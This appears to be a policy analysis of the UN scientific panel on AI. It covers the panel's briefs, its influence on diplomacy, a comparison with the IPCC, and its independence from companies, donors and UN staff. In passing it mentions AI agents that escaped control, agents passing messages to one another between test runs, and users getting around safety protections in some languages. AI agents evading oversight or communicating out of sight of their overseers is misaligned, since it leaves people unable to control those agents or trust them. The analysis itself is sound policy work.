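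Having access to an AI system does not guarantee that it will work well. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by a network of UN innovation staff, says that AI systems perform substantially worse in many underrepresented languages and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some of them. The Panel had reported both problems in July. The brief adds that governments can respond by having native speakers help write the tests. A ministry could then check whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice in the local language before putting it in clinics.

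Governments like to announce their computing power, models and number of people trained, all of which are easy to measure. The Panel points out that these figures leave out expertise, relevant data, working institutions and the ability to evaluate and govern AI. A country could train 10,000 people and still have nobody in the health ministry who can tell whether a supplier's test results are sound.

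Countries taking these routes can avoid some of the risks of their own AI systems, but an agent built in California can still reach a hospital's computers in Dakar, whatever kind of AI the hospital uses. The Panel itself made this clear in September when it warned about failures that cross borders. Its conclusion, as reported by Xinhua, that these countries can "sidestep many AI risks" therefore needs more caution.

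### Balance and speed

Judging by its two briefs, the Panel has divided its attention fairly evenly. It wrote first about losing control of the most advanced AI, a danger that researchers in rich countries have studied most, and two months later about capacity, the main demand of the Group of 77. The capacity brief does not cover everything the bloc asked about. The UN's summary includes skills, data, languages and institutions, but not technology transfer, patents or who should pay, the issues on which governments disagree most.

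The two sets of concerns also overlap. A country with few security specialists may suffer more from a runaway AI agent than one with many. At a summit on AI safety in November, the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, said that a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, according to Xinhua's Chinese service.

The Panel published the agents brief only about two months after OpenAI's July audit. It released the brief unedited so that leaders would have it during the General Assembly's High-Level Week, according to Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026).

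Haste led to a small error in the press release, which prints one of Lu's sentences twice. The greater risk is a mistake in the analysis that a slower review would have caught, especially when so much of the evidence concerns one incident that others are still investigating. As a sensible safeguard, the Panel promises to post updated versions at the same web address and list the earlier ones, so readers can check what it has changed. This helps only readers who return to the page, and a minister briefed in September probably won't do so.

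### What would count as influence

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly given one of the Panel's findings as a reason for changing a law, a budget or a negotiating position. Such a case would be better evidence of influence than praise for the Panel or repetition of its ideas, which a government can offer without doing anything differently. However, the July report is only five months old, and officials do not always say where they got an idea.

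The Panel had not yet published anything when its co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June, so the briefing could not have changed much. Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, called the briefing "the beginning of a continuing conversation", according to the UN transcript. Countries had three minutes each to speak, and groups had five.

Some of those wishes may have influenced the Panel. The capacity brief fits the United Kingdom's request for work on evaluation methods and shared tools, and India's request for equal attention to the benefits for developing countries. The Panel could have chosen the same subject without those requests, because the Group of 77 had been asking for help with capacity since the negotiations.

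Maria Ressa told delegates that the Panel's members had found it "remarkably easy" to agree across national lines, and that "if science can hold together across these divides, then governance can" too. But the members only had to agree on what the evidence shows, while governments also have to agree on who pays, who gives up an advantage and who makes the rules. Better evidence may not help them agree on any of these.

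### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with delegations from 163 countries, including the United States. Delegates had to work out how to regulate a technology that was changing faster than its rules, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026).

The Panel had published its report the Wednesday before. In the press release, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Guterres urged leaders "to use this shared evidence to act together, and without delay". According to the United Nations FAQ on the Panel, all member states get its assessments at the same time, which supports informed and equal participation in the Dialogue. They had two full working days to read this report's 58 pages before the Dialogue opened on Monday. A large ministry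 could divide the chapters among its specialists, but a mission with two diplomats would have struggled to read more than the summary.

The Dialogue in Geneva produced no declaration or decision, and the General Assembly had not asked for one. Instead, its two co-chairs published a summary in September. According to the Center on International Cooperation, they wrote that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which covers most of what governments would need to settle in a negotiation.

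The agreement they saw emerging on "capacity, not access alone" resembles the Panel's argument in July that access to AI is not control over it. However, many delegations held that view long before the Panel existed. The Panel may have given them better evidence for it, which would be useful but would not show that anyone had changed their mind.

### High-Level Week and the Security Council

That September, AI came up in 128 of 194 statements in the Assembly's General Debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) gives a later count of 135 leaders. Neither figure shows how many leaders cited the Panel, and after a summer of news about escaped agents, many would have raised AI even without the Panel.

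On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France convened it and argued that AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses, which would make the subject a matter for the Council. This fits the Panel's suggestion that AI safety may be becoming a question of collective security. The Panel's brief appeared two days before the meeting, but France had almost certainly planned a meeting of ministers well before that, so the brief may have informed the discussion but probably did not prompt the meeting.

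Speaking to the UN Security Council, Bengio called for frontier AI licensing, which would require developers to get official permission for their most advanced systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The Panel has not proposed licensing, and Bengio had told a journalist in July that the Panel makes no recommendations.

The Panel's co-chair is free to hold views on policy, since the rule against prescribing policy applies to the Panel's reports. But delegates cannot easily separate his opinion from his office, especially two days after the Panel published a brief on the same danger. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and the co-chair's appeal for licensing gave him an example of such drift.

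The United States and China also reached a narrow deal on AI incidents that month. The Panel had found that no single country sees enough incidents, which is a good argument for such a deal. There is no sign that either government used that argument, and both also had the summer's events to consider.

### Use outside national governments

On 3 October 2026, Lebanon's National Human Rights Commission published *When AI Agents Cross the Line*, a long commentary on the agents brief. It is perhaps the clearest example of what the Panel's supporters had hoped for, since a public body in a small country without a frontier AI company could work from the same assessment as officials in Washington. The commission can advise the Lebanese government but does not make its laws.

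Researchers have used the brief too. Rosenbacke and colleagues adopt its conclusion that stopping one incident gives no assurance about more capable systems, then ask which named person in a company has the authority to stop one. They also suggest why the Panel's options may have led to little action so far. In a single month, they write, the debate produced a call to slow down, a code of conduct, a strategy for Europe and "a UN panel's list of options", each with details to argue over. They would prefer one small step that a company could take on its own.

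### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November, and more than 250 delegates from governments, companies, universities and other organisations attended. The Panel timed its capacity brief for the meeting. The resulting Bridgetown Call to Action urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

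Guterres went further and asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another. That is very close to the options in the agents brief, and he knew the Panel's work, having praised its July report. But he can only ask governments to act, and his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the framework because he leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026) notes.

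Others also had influence in Bridgetown. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded a call from Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, for control of frontier models. Mottley reported that participants wanted an international initiative to keep such models under human control. The Panel, the two Nordic leaders or simply the news could partly explain why they wanted this.

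To build capacity, participants proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Shared computing is one of the Panel's own examples. But the Panel had just reported that data was the most reusable and most neglected investment, and Xinhua's account of the summit mentions no similar plan for data. If the Panel's evidence had closely guided the proposals, they would probably have put data first.

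### The Panel in UN negotiations

So far, governments have negotiated about the Panel more than they have used its findings in negotiations. In late November, 57 countries voted against the Russian draft resolution on support for the Panel and the Global Dialogue, and nothing reported about the dispute suggests that it was about the Panel's findings.

The consultations on "common understandings" before the Dialogue in May 2027 will be a better test. The two ambassadors who lead them must choose themes and find wording that governments can accept. If they make incident reporting a priority and cite the agents brief, the Panel will have helped set the agenda. Its influence would be clearer if a government that had opposed sharing incident reports agreed to do so because of the evidence, and said so.

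## How much say governments should have: the Panel and the IPCC

The Panel grew out of calls for an AI equivalent of the IPCC, but governments have far less control over its text. They appointed the Panel's members but had no part in writing its July report. In the IPCC, governments agree on what each report will cover, comment on drafts and approve the summary line by line.

In his Council on Foreign Relations article, Tony Oweke writes that a body of this kind needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility. Governments see a body as legitimate if it responds to their priorities, represents many kinds of country and understands the politics around a decision. Its credibility depends on rigorous methods and the freedom to publish evidence that governments would rather not see. People stop trusting the results if governments are too involved in the writing, but scientists who work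 in isolation may produce a sound report that ministries can't use.

### How the IPCC makes a report

The UN set up the IPCC in 1988 to review climate science, the effects of climate change and the possible responses. As Bommasani recounts in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), its original task also covered recommendations and elements for "a possible future international convention on climate". Nobody has asked the Panel to prepare for a treaty. The IPCC now calls its work policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, and the Panel's own terms use almost the same wording.

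A full assessment goes through six stages:

1. Governments agree on the scope of the report.
2. Governments and organisations nominate experts, sending a CV, a list of publications and a field of expertise for each.
3. The Bureau, a leadership group that governments elect, selects the authors. It looks for expertise and for a balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines.
4. The authors write drafts in three working groups, on the physical science, on the impacts of climate change and adaptation to it, and on ways to limit it.
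5. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts over several rounds, and the authors revise them.
6. Governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists can veto any change that does not reflect the science.

IPCC authors meet repeatedly and try to agree on findings by argument rather than by vote. Where they fail, they can describe the competing interpretations in the report. They also express uncertainty in fixed terms, so an official can compare chapters by different authors. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%.

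Governments approve the summary by consensus, as Morse, Trager and Lall note in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). One government can therefore hold up a sentence, and the scientists can refuse a rewording that the evidence does not support. If neither side gives way, the practical solution is to make the sentence vaguer or cut it. The full chapters still contain the evidence, but the summary is the part most ministers read.

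The IPCC's assessment cycle takes five years according to Bommasani and six to seven according to Oweke. The IPCC has completed six assessments since 1988, or about one every six years, which is closer to Oweke's figure.

In 2010 Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, and Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, to review the IPCC's whole process. Governments will conduct the Panel's review in September 2027, and they may care more about whether the Panel is useful to them than about whether its methods are sound.

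### The biodiversity body

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) does similar work on nature. According to Oweke, governments there also help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries. A plenary of all member states sets the rules on matters such as conflicts of interest, decision-making and the experts' roles, and a bureau administers them.

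An IPBES assessment takes about three years, roughly half as long as an IPCC cycle, so government approval does not have to mean waiting six or seven years. But Panel members also serve three-year terms, so on the IPBES timetable, those who took office in February 2026 would finish their first assessment just as they left.

The long cycles leave time for many people to look for mistakes before a report comes out, and Oweke credits them with helping the final text stand up to scientific scrutiny. The executive summary of the Panel's July report contained at least two errors, one on the speed of materials discovery and one on the share of jobs that are new. Outside review would have had a good chance of catching both.

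### The Panel beside the IPCC

| | IPCC | The Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Governments and organisations nominate; a bureau that governments elect selects | Anyone may apply; the Secretary-General recommends 40 and the Assembly appoints them |
| Who sets the agenda | Governments agree on the scope | The members, within the resolution's limits |
| Who makes the working rules | A plenary of governments | The members |
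| Who writes | Authors in three working groups | Members in seven working groups |
| Who reviews drafts | Outside experts and governments, over several rounds | The members; outside review is optional |
| Who approves the result | Governments, line by line for the summary | The members |
| How reports express uncertainty | Fixed terms tied to probabilities | Mostly ordinary wording, with a list of evidence gaps |
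| How often they appear | A full assessment every six to seven years | A report every year, with briefs in between |
| How many people do the work | A far larger team of authors, plus outside reviewers | 40 members, with 12 UN rapporteurs and drafting staff |

According to the Panel's FAQ, its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The secretariat supports the members but does not direct their scientific work. Under UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, governments appoint the members, hear from the co-chairs up to twice a year and may change the Panel's terms in 2027, but they have no power over the text of its reports.

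Who sets the agenda may matter as much as who approves the text. When IPCC governments agree on the scope of a report, they commit to its questions before anyone knows the answers. A government that had asked how AI affects garment workers would find it awkward to dismiss the answer as irrelevant. The Panel's members chose their own subjects for the July report, and most governments first gave their views 12 days before it came out.

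The Panel's language also makes it harder to tell strong claims from weak ones. The Panel writes in the executive summary of its July report that AI "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60%" for researchers screening scientific papers. Two paragraphs later, it writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The first "may" refers to measurements from a few research settings and the second to a future event of unknown probability, so the word doesn't show how confident the members are in either claim.

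The Panel has only 40 members, so each has to cover a wide range of subjects. If every member had joined only one working group, each group would have had about six people. One group deals with science, health, education and agriculture together. Nine rapporteurs from UN bodies and three drafting staff supported the members. The IPCC's three working groups have many more authors and divide a single subject, climate change.

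### The case for letting governments approve

Governments find it harder to disown a text that they have approved. Bommasani cites 2017 research by Riousset and colleagues on IPCC summaries. Once a summary is approved, negotiators in the UN climate talks are not supposed to reopen its content, which gives it what the researchers call a "perceived binding force". A delegate can still object that a target would cost too much, but is in a weak position to dispute the warming behind it.

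The Panel's findings have no similar protection. When governments seek "common understandings" on AI before the May 2027 Dialogue, any of them can dispute any sentence the Panel has written, because none of them has agreed to it. If a group of countries wants to share reports of AI incidents and cites the Panel's finding that no single country sees enough of them, another government can reply that this is the opinion of 40 individuals. The governments may then go over the evidence again, which the Panel was meant to spare them.

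Approval also requires officials to read the text, which is a less obvious benefit. A government that must accept or contest each line of a summary needs people in several ministries who understand it. Delegations had two working days to read the Panel's July report before the Geneva Dialogue, and they were not required to take a position on it.

Governments might also have enforced the rule against policy advice better than the members did. An American delegation would almost certainly have objected to the July report's suggestion of a UN-based platform. India and Switzerland, which had both warned against policy prescription, might have questioned the report's sentences about what is "needed" or "required". Removing those passages would have taken little science out of the report.

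The effect has limits, since years of taking part in the IPCC and IPBES did not stop President Trump from ordering American withdrawal from both in January 2026. But leaving was a public act that other governments noticed, whereas a government can ignore the Panel without taking any action.

### The case against

Approval is slow, and Oweke reports that it has become harder in the IPCC as climate change has become more politicised. Governments have more reason to contest findings that matter more to their interests, so delays tend to affect the sentences that other governments most need.

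The Panel's members published their brief on AI agents about two months after OpenAI's July audit. The United States rejects the Panel's role and has an interest in how the world describes its companies. Under a consensus rule, its delegates could have disputed every paragraph of the brief until the General Assembly's High-Level Week was over. Russia or China could have done the same with a brief about one of their own companies.

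Dilution is a greater danger in AI than in climate science because many of the findings are about governments themselves. In July the Panel wrote that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". Its references include a 2026 study in *Nature* on how state control of the media influences language models. The UN's 193 member governments would be very unlikely to agree to the Panel's wording by consensus, since some of them control their own media. They would probably have settled on a statement about the importance of information integrity that was acceptable to everyone but uninformative.

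Line-by-line approval may also favour the strongest countries, even though it gives every government the same formal rights. The Panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. In a dispute over what a model can do, a delegation backed by a national testing centre could cite its own results, while most other delegations would have to choose whom to believe. Governments wanted the Panel partly to avoid having to make that choice.

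But even without governments, scientists' need to agree with one another still creates pressure towards the middle. Bommasani describes a long-standing criticism of the IPCC, made by Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues in 2007. They argued that the search for consensus leads authors to concentrate on expected outcomes with numerical estimates, which are the easiest to agree on. More extreme possibilities then get less attention, although policymakers need to know about them.

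This weakness could be worse in AI. Bommasani points out that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, the subject a search for consensus is most likely to leave out. Maria Ressa acknowledged this tendency towards middle positions when she described the July report to governments. The Panel thus avoids the vetoes that governments hold in the IPCC but keeps one of the main drawbacks of writing by consensus. It could reduce this drawback by reporting the range of its members' views on a disputed risk instead of only what nearly all of them accept.

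### Where the comparison with climate fails

The most obvious difference is how fast the subject changes. Climate scientists revise their findings, but the way carbon dioxide traps heat stays the same over a six-year IPCC cycle. Over the same period, even at the slower rate in the July report, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete would double ten times, a roughly thousandfold increase. Nobody can say whether the trend will last that long, but an assessment that started with today's agents would describe obsolete ones by the time governments approved it.

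Climate scientists can also collect much of their evidence from public sources, such as weather stations, satellites and ice cores, whereas much of the best evidence on AI belongs to the companies that build it. Bommasani notes that researchers still know very little about what people use AI models for, although NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025. More papers will not fill that gap unless companies share their usage records.

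This is an argument both for and against government involvement. Approving a summary would not give the authors any new data, and a government with a large AI industry might use the approval stage to protect its companies' secrets. But governments, unlike the Panel, can pass laws that require companies to disclose information. If a group of governments had asked for an assessment of AI's energy use, for instance, they would have had a reason to make companies report their energy use.

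The third difference is that AI research has less settled theory behind it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on the best available methods for quantifying the risks of advanced AI, even though the code of practice under the EU's AI Act tells developers to use "state of the art" ones.

They contrast AI with nuclear power. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a disastrous accident by combining the probabilities of the smaller failures that could lead to it. That method works if engineers can list in advance the ways a reactor might fail. General-purpose AI systems do many jobs in settings that nobody has fully described, so a list of their possible failures would always have gaps. A list drawn up in early 2026 might well have left out agents passing messages to one another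 between test runs.

The Panel therefore can't simply copy the IPCC's probability terms. The members would need a probability to call a loss of control "unlikely" in the IPCC's sense, and in September they found that no reliable estimate exists. The IPCC's second scale would suit them better, because it grades confidence in a finding from very low to very high, according to how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. On that scale, the Panel could have marked its claim about AI and mathematics scores as high confidence and its comparison of American and Danish jobs as low confidence.

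AI is also a less unified subject than climate change. Morse and colleagues expected the Panel to deal with a wider range of issues than any traditional scientific panel. The physicists, economists and engineers who write for the IPCC all work on the warming of the planet and can use it as a common measure, but a child-safety researcher and a supply-chain specialist on the Panel have no such measure, and neither do the ministries that would have to approve their work.

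Together, these differences are a strong argument against a final stage at which every government must agree, but a much weaker one against asking governments what they need to know or letting them comment on a draft.

### A council of governments with a two-thirds vote

Several groups suggested ways of combining scientific independence with political support. The most detailed proposal came from Morse and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in April 2025, while governments were still discussing the first draft of the resolution. That draft had two committees of individual experts. Morse and colleagues kept one, with 15 to 20 members, but replaced the other with an AI Advisory Council of 40 governments, which the General Assembly would elect for three years.

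The experts would write the annual report, using material from four working groups of 15 to 20 people each. In all, about 70 to 100 experts would have shared the work that 40 do now. The Council would approve the list of experts, any budget and the final report. Any government on the Council could add a footnote recording its dissent from a passage, but changing the wording would require the agreement of two-thirds of the Council, or 27 of the 40 governments.

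Morse and colleagues based the Council on bodies that oversee other complex technologies. The International Civil Aviation Organization has a council of 36 states that appoints its expert commission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a board of 35 that approves updates to its safety standards. Morse and colleagues chose a two-thirds vote instead of the consensus used by the IPCC because a yearly report would leave no time for long disputes.

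Under these rules, no single government could block a finding, which is an improvement on the IPCC. But the experts would lose the protection that IPCC scientists have. If 27 governments wanted to soften a passage on facial recognition, they could overrule the expert committee, however good the evidence. Even governments that disagree about much else may want to soften passages on surveillance.

The footnotes are the stronger part of the design because they would let a government disagree in the report itself without delaying or weakening it, and readers could see how many governments objected and to what. The proposal's practical weakness is that it depends on the leading AI countries taking seats. Morse and colleagues warned that leaving them out would seriously damage the Panel's credibility, but after the American speech of February 2026 it seems doubtful that the United States would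 have wanted a seat.

They also wanted the expert committee to represent every credible position on a disputed question, and to meet separate councils from industry and civil society three times a year to discuss its draft. They would have barred people with current ties to companies or governments from the committee, which would have excluded several of the Panel's present members.

### Peer review, several reports or a research conference

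In a submission to the UN, AI Policy Lab (2025) proposed a simpler safeguard. A separate Scientific Advisory Board would oversee and peer-review the work of a small panel with flexible working groups. This is the check the Panel most clearly lacks. Its members review one another's drafts, but people who have met several times a week to write a report together are poorly placed to notice what they have all missed. An outside board would need some weeks to review each report, but it could review an urgent brief within days or after publication.

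*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) summarises a proposal by Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis to divide the task among several reports with different contributors, because countries differ in their priorities and expertise. Under their proposal, the UN panel would cover AI's benefits as well as its risks, to give as many governments as possible a reason to take part, and would involve policymakers as the IPCC does. The UN included benefits in the panel's scope but did not adopt the role for policymakers.

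Bommasani's proposal departs furthest from the IPCC on government involvement, since it gives governments no role. He wants NeurIPS to lead the search for scientific consensus on AI policy. The conference drew more than 16,000 people in person in 2024, so it can reach far more researchers than any appointed panel. He distinguishes between producing evidence, bringing it together and forming a consensus on it, and he argued before the Panel existed that nobody was forming a consensus for AI.

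He suggests starting with three trials. NeurIPS could set up a permanent working group, invite papers that try to settle disputed questions, and hold debates, surveying researchers before and after. He names two possible subjects, the choice of tests for AI models and the thresholds above which rules should apply. The Biden administration, for example, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Some researchers defend such thresholds, others consider computing power a poor guide to risk, and a third group would use it only alongside other measures.

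A conference could answer such technical questions better than a body of 40 people from many fields, but it would do less well on the questions that brought most governments to the UN. Researchers who can get a visa and pay for the trip are not a fair sample of the world, though Bommasani hopes that online participation would help. He also acknowledges that AI companies help fund NeurIPS and that many of its leaders and participants work for them. The conference's findings might carry far more weight with a laboratory in California than with a ministry in Kampala.

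### What the Panel could still adopt

Some of these features would need a new decision by the General Assembly. The members could introduce others themselves, because the resolution leaves their working methods almost entirely to them.

| Proposed feature | Who proposed it | Does the Panel have it? | What it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of governments that approves reports | Morse and colleagues | No | A new Assembly resolution |
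| Footnotes recording governments' dissent | Morse and colleagues | No | The members' agreement to print them |
| All credible positions on disputed questions | Morse and colleagues | In a few places | A change in how members write |
| Regular meetings on drafts with industry and civil society | Morse and colleagues | None announced | Time and staff |
| Separate board for peer review | AI Policy Lab | No | Informal review now; a permanent board might need the Assembly |
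| Surveys of researchers | Bommasani | No | Someone else to run them |

The members may only bring together existing research, so they could not survey thousands of AI researchers themselves, but they could cite a survey run by NeurIPS. Readers could then see whether the "broad consensus" of 40 members matches opinion in the wider field, which they now have to take on trust.

The Panel would probably gain the most credibility by being open about its disagreements. Tucker and colleagues, who criticised the July report for smoothing over members' differences, argue that climate scientists had to earn public trust through transparency and that the Panel cannot assume it. The IPCC publishes dissenting comments from authors and reviewers. The Panel's members have already shown that they can record objections internally, so publishing them would require a decision more than new procedures.

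The most promising way to improve political legitimacy is to involve governments earlier and let them comment, while the Panel's members keep control of the text. The members could publish an outline of each annual report, invite written comments from every government, and print the comments with their replies. If the members rejected a change, anyone could read why. This would give developing countries much of the voice they wanted in 2025, and a government that tried to weaken a finding would have to do so in public.

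It would take a few weeks, which the Panel did not have in 2026. The report due in May 2027 has a longer schedule, and the co-chairs may hear governments' views twice a year. A meeting while members were still choosing their subjects would be far more useful than one days before publication.

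## Whether the Panel is independent of companies, donors and the UN

Keeping governments away from the text does not protect the Panel from other influences. Companies employ some of its members and fund much of their field, donors pay for its meetings, and UN staff run its secretariat. The members also have careers and research interests. Yoshua Bengio told governments in June that the Panel was independent of "any company, government, or institution, even the UN itself", according to the UN transcript. Maria Ressa was more guarded. She said that governments and "a heavily industry-funded field" still exert a pull on the members, and added, "We felt it."

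Ressa distinguished interest in the Panel, which she called healthy, from interference. Interference means somebody tries to change a finding, but findings can be biased without it. A professor who hopes for a company's computing grant next year may choose milder wording without being asked. Conflict-of-interest rules exist mainly for cases like this, which the professor may not even notice.

### Members who work for technology companies

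Tony Oweke writes in his Council on Foreign Relations article that rich and poor countries disagreed about how much say governments should have, but widely agreed that the Panel needed protection from large technology companies. He doubts the Panel can have that protection when four of its members have their main jobs at such companies (Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce). He notes that some of these firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research.

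The July report refers to work by some members' employers. The first AI system that the Panel credits with a benefit in the executive summary is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and comes from Google DeepMind, where Joëlle Barral works. The references include a post by Sberbank's technology arm about its GigaChat models, and Andrei Neznamov, the member to whom Ukraine objected, is a manager at Sberbank. Neither case is evidence of bias. More than 3 million researchers use AlphaFold's predictions, so almost any panel would have mentioned it. But readers cannot tell whether Barral worked on that passage.

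The September brief on AI agents made independence harder to judge because it was about one company, OpenAI. No member lists OpenAI as an employer, but Microsoft is one of its largest investors, and Google and Meta compete with it. An investor would prefer a mild account of the incident, while a competitor might prefer a harsh one. The Panel does not appear to have said whether its members from Microsoft, Google and Meta recused themselves.

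Such people can be useful on the Panel, which cannot demand companies' data. Someone who has worked in a company laboratory can tell colleagues that a published claim is implausible, or that a company already keeps the records it says it cannot provide. According to the news site Citizen Portal, a UN official said in February that the Panel and private research laboratories would exchange views, with safeguards against conflicts of interest.

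This advantage has limits. Company employees have to keep their employers' secrets, so they bring general experience rather than unpublished test results. The Panel could also get much of the same knowledge without giving company employees seats, since the resolution lets it consult outside experts informally. The committee that Morse and colleagues proposed, with no current company ties, would have worked this way. A less drastic rule would keep the four members but require them to leave discussions of their employer, a competitor or a company in which their employer has invested.

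Removing company employees from the Panel would not end companies' influence, because industry also funds much university research. Oweke argues that this money has skewed the field towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. Even if all 40 members were independent, the Panel would have little to report about harms that few people have studied.

Company influence can also enter through the sources. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, traces the July report's claims about dangerous cyber capabilities to two Anthropic web pages and a post by Mozilla. One of the Anthropic pages announced Glasswing, a project in which Mozilla took part. The blog calls this a closed circle of self-interested documents, which is too harsh on Mozilla, since it was counting faults in its own browser. Still, a project partner is a less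 independent source than an outside laboratory, and the Panel could have told readers about the partnership.

### Who pays

Panel members are unpaid, and the resolution gives the Panel no new budget, so travel and in-person meetings depend largely on donors. At the end of the July report, the secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for financial and in-kind contributions, and says the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. The Omidyar Network is the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar.

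The secretariat does not give amounts, separate money from help in kind, or mention conditions. These details matter more than the donors' names. If the Omidyar Network paid for a few flights, the Panel could easily manage without it, but if it paid half the costs, members might hesitate to upset it. A grant for a brief on one subject also influences what the Panel writes about, while a grant for meetings in general leaves it free to choose.

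Governments seem to have wanted more disclosed about voluntary contributions than the contributors' names. In the second revision of the resolution, on 4 June 2025, the co-facilitators only encouraged such contributions. In the third, on 24 June, they added that the contributions were to be "made public in the interest of full transparency", and the UN General Assembly kept that wording. The clause covers the contributions themselves, so publishing only the contributors' names arguably falls short of it.

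In Tech Policy Press, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues) point out that the Panel warns that a few rich economies and companies control AI, while three high-income governments and a fund built on technology wealth support its work. They say this is not evidence that donors have gained control of the Panel. The awkward contrast would be hard to avoid entirely, because the countries and foundations with money to spare are mostly in the rich world.

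Some donors have different aims from those of AI companies. The Omidyar Network describes its mission as moving the digital revolution towards "shared power, prosperity and possibility". Anamitra Deb, one of its managing directors, contributed to *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*. A donor with these views might welcome the July report's passage on a UN-based platform for AI discussions. Nothing suggests that the fund asked for it, but funders that promote a cause have an interest in the findings, as do funders that sell a product.

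The UN's digital technology office, ODET, handles the fundraising, with two staff members assigned to that and to logistics. Most members therefore don't have to ask for money. Bengio asked governments in June to pay for more in-person meetings, but he did so in front of the whole Assembly.

### The Byline Times investigation

On 25 September 2026, four days after the Panel released its brief on OpenAI's agents, the British newspaper *Byline Times* reported that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which the Panel has assessed (Ahmed, 2026). The investigation's headline was *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*. No other news organisation appears to have confirmed the investigation.

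The resolution requires members to disclose their conflicts of interest, so the UN should know of some, and acknowledging them doesn't amount to admitting bias. It would be more worrying if 40 leading AI experts had declared none. The important question is how the UN handled each conflict, for instance whether it asked a member to stay out of a discussion.

A tie to a company's funder is also weaker than a tie to the company, and its importance depends on the kind of funding. For example, a foundation might support an institute where a Panel member works. If the foundation also gave money to OpenAI when it was a small non-profit laboratory, it may have nothing to gain from a favourable report. If it instead bought shares in Anthropic, it could make or lose money when governments act on the Panel's findings, so it has a financial reason to want a particular finding. Both links belong in a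 public declaration.

The most direct links of this kind are through members' employers. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Google in Anthropic.

Showing that a tie influenced the Panel would require finding a passage that the Panel softened or left out. The agents brief is evidence against such influence, since an investor in OpenAI would hardly have wanted the Panel to criticize basic security lapses. But one critical brief does not show that the Panel has treated every company this way, and outsiders cannot look for a pattern without published declarations.

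### The secretariat

Governments refused to let ODET alone support the Panel. Other UN bodies share the work, but ODET coordinates it. The July report lists 21 people in the secretariat, including its head, Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy. Eight ODET staff handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. Nine rapporteurs come from five other UN bodies, and three people from the United Nations University help with drafting and editing.

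ODET has policy aims of its own. It works on AI governance for the Secretary-General and would probably gain staff, money or influence if governments gave the UN a larger role. Oweke writes that UN bodies lobby governments for wording that strengthens their own mandates, and sometimes give advice based on "self-serving interpretations of rules and procedure". ODET therefore has a motive to encourage findings that favour the UN, though it may never act on that motive.

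The main safeguard is a footnote to the staff list, under which the three drafting staff answer to the Panel on the substance and wording of what they write, and to the United Nations University on administrative matters. If members tell a drafter to cut a paragraph about the UN's role, the drafter has to cut it, even if ODET would prefer to keep it. The three must still follow the secretariat's timetable and share their text with it. ODET can therefore see drafts, but it has no authority to change them.

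The footnote does not cover the nine rapporteurs, and the report does not explain what they did. Rapporteurs usually take notes and summarise discussions, and a summary can shape what a group believes it has agreed. Seven of the nine come from UNESCO, the ITU and the UN human rights office, which all have AI programmes and views on how to govern AI. The United Kingdom asked in June how members and non-members had shared the drafting, and the footnote answers that question for only three of the 12 people involved.

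Oweke recalls that governments pictured the UN giving administrative and logistical help, not advice. In its FAQ, the Panel describes the secretariat's role as "logistical, administrative and other substantive support as requested by the Panel". Substantive support goes further than that, although the members have to ask for it first.

The secretariat can also affect how people understand the Panel through publicity. ODET staff are the press contacts for the September brief, and the press release made stronger claims than the brief, though Panel members may have chosen that wording themselves. The Panel could settle this by disclosing who writes and approves its press releases.

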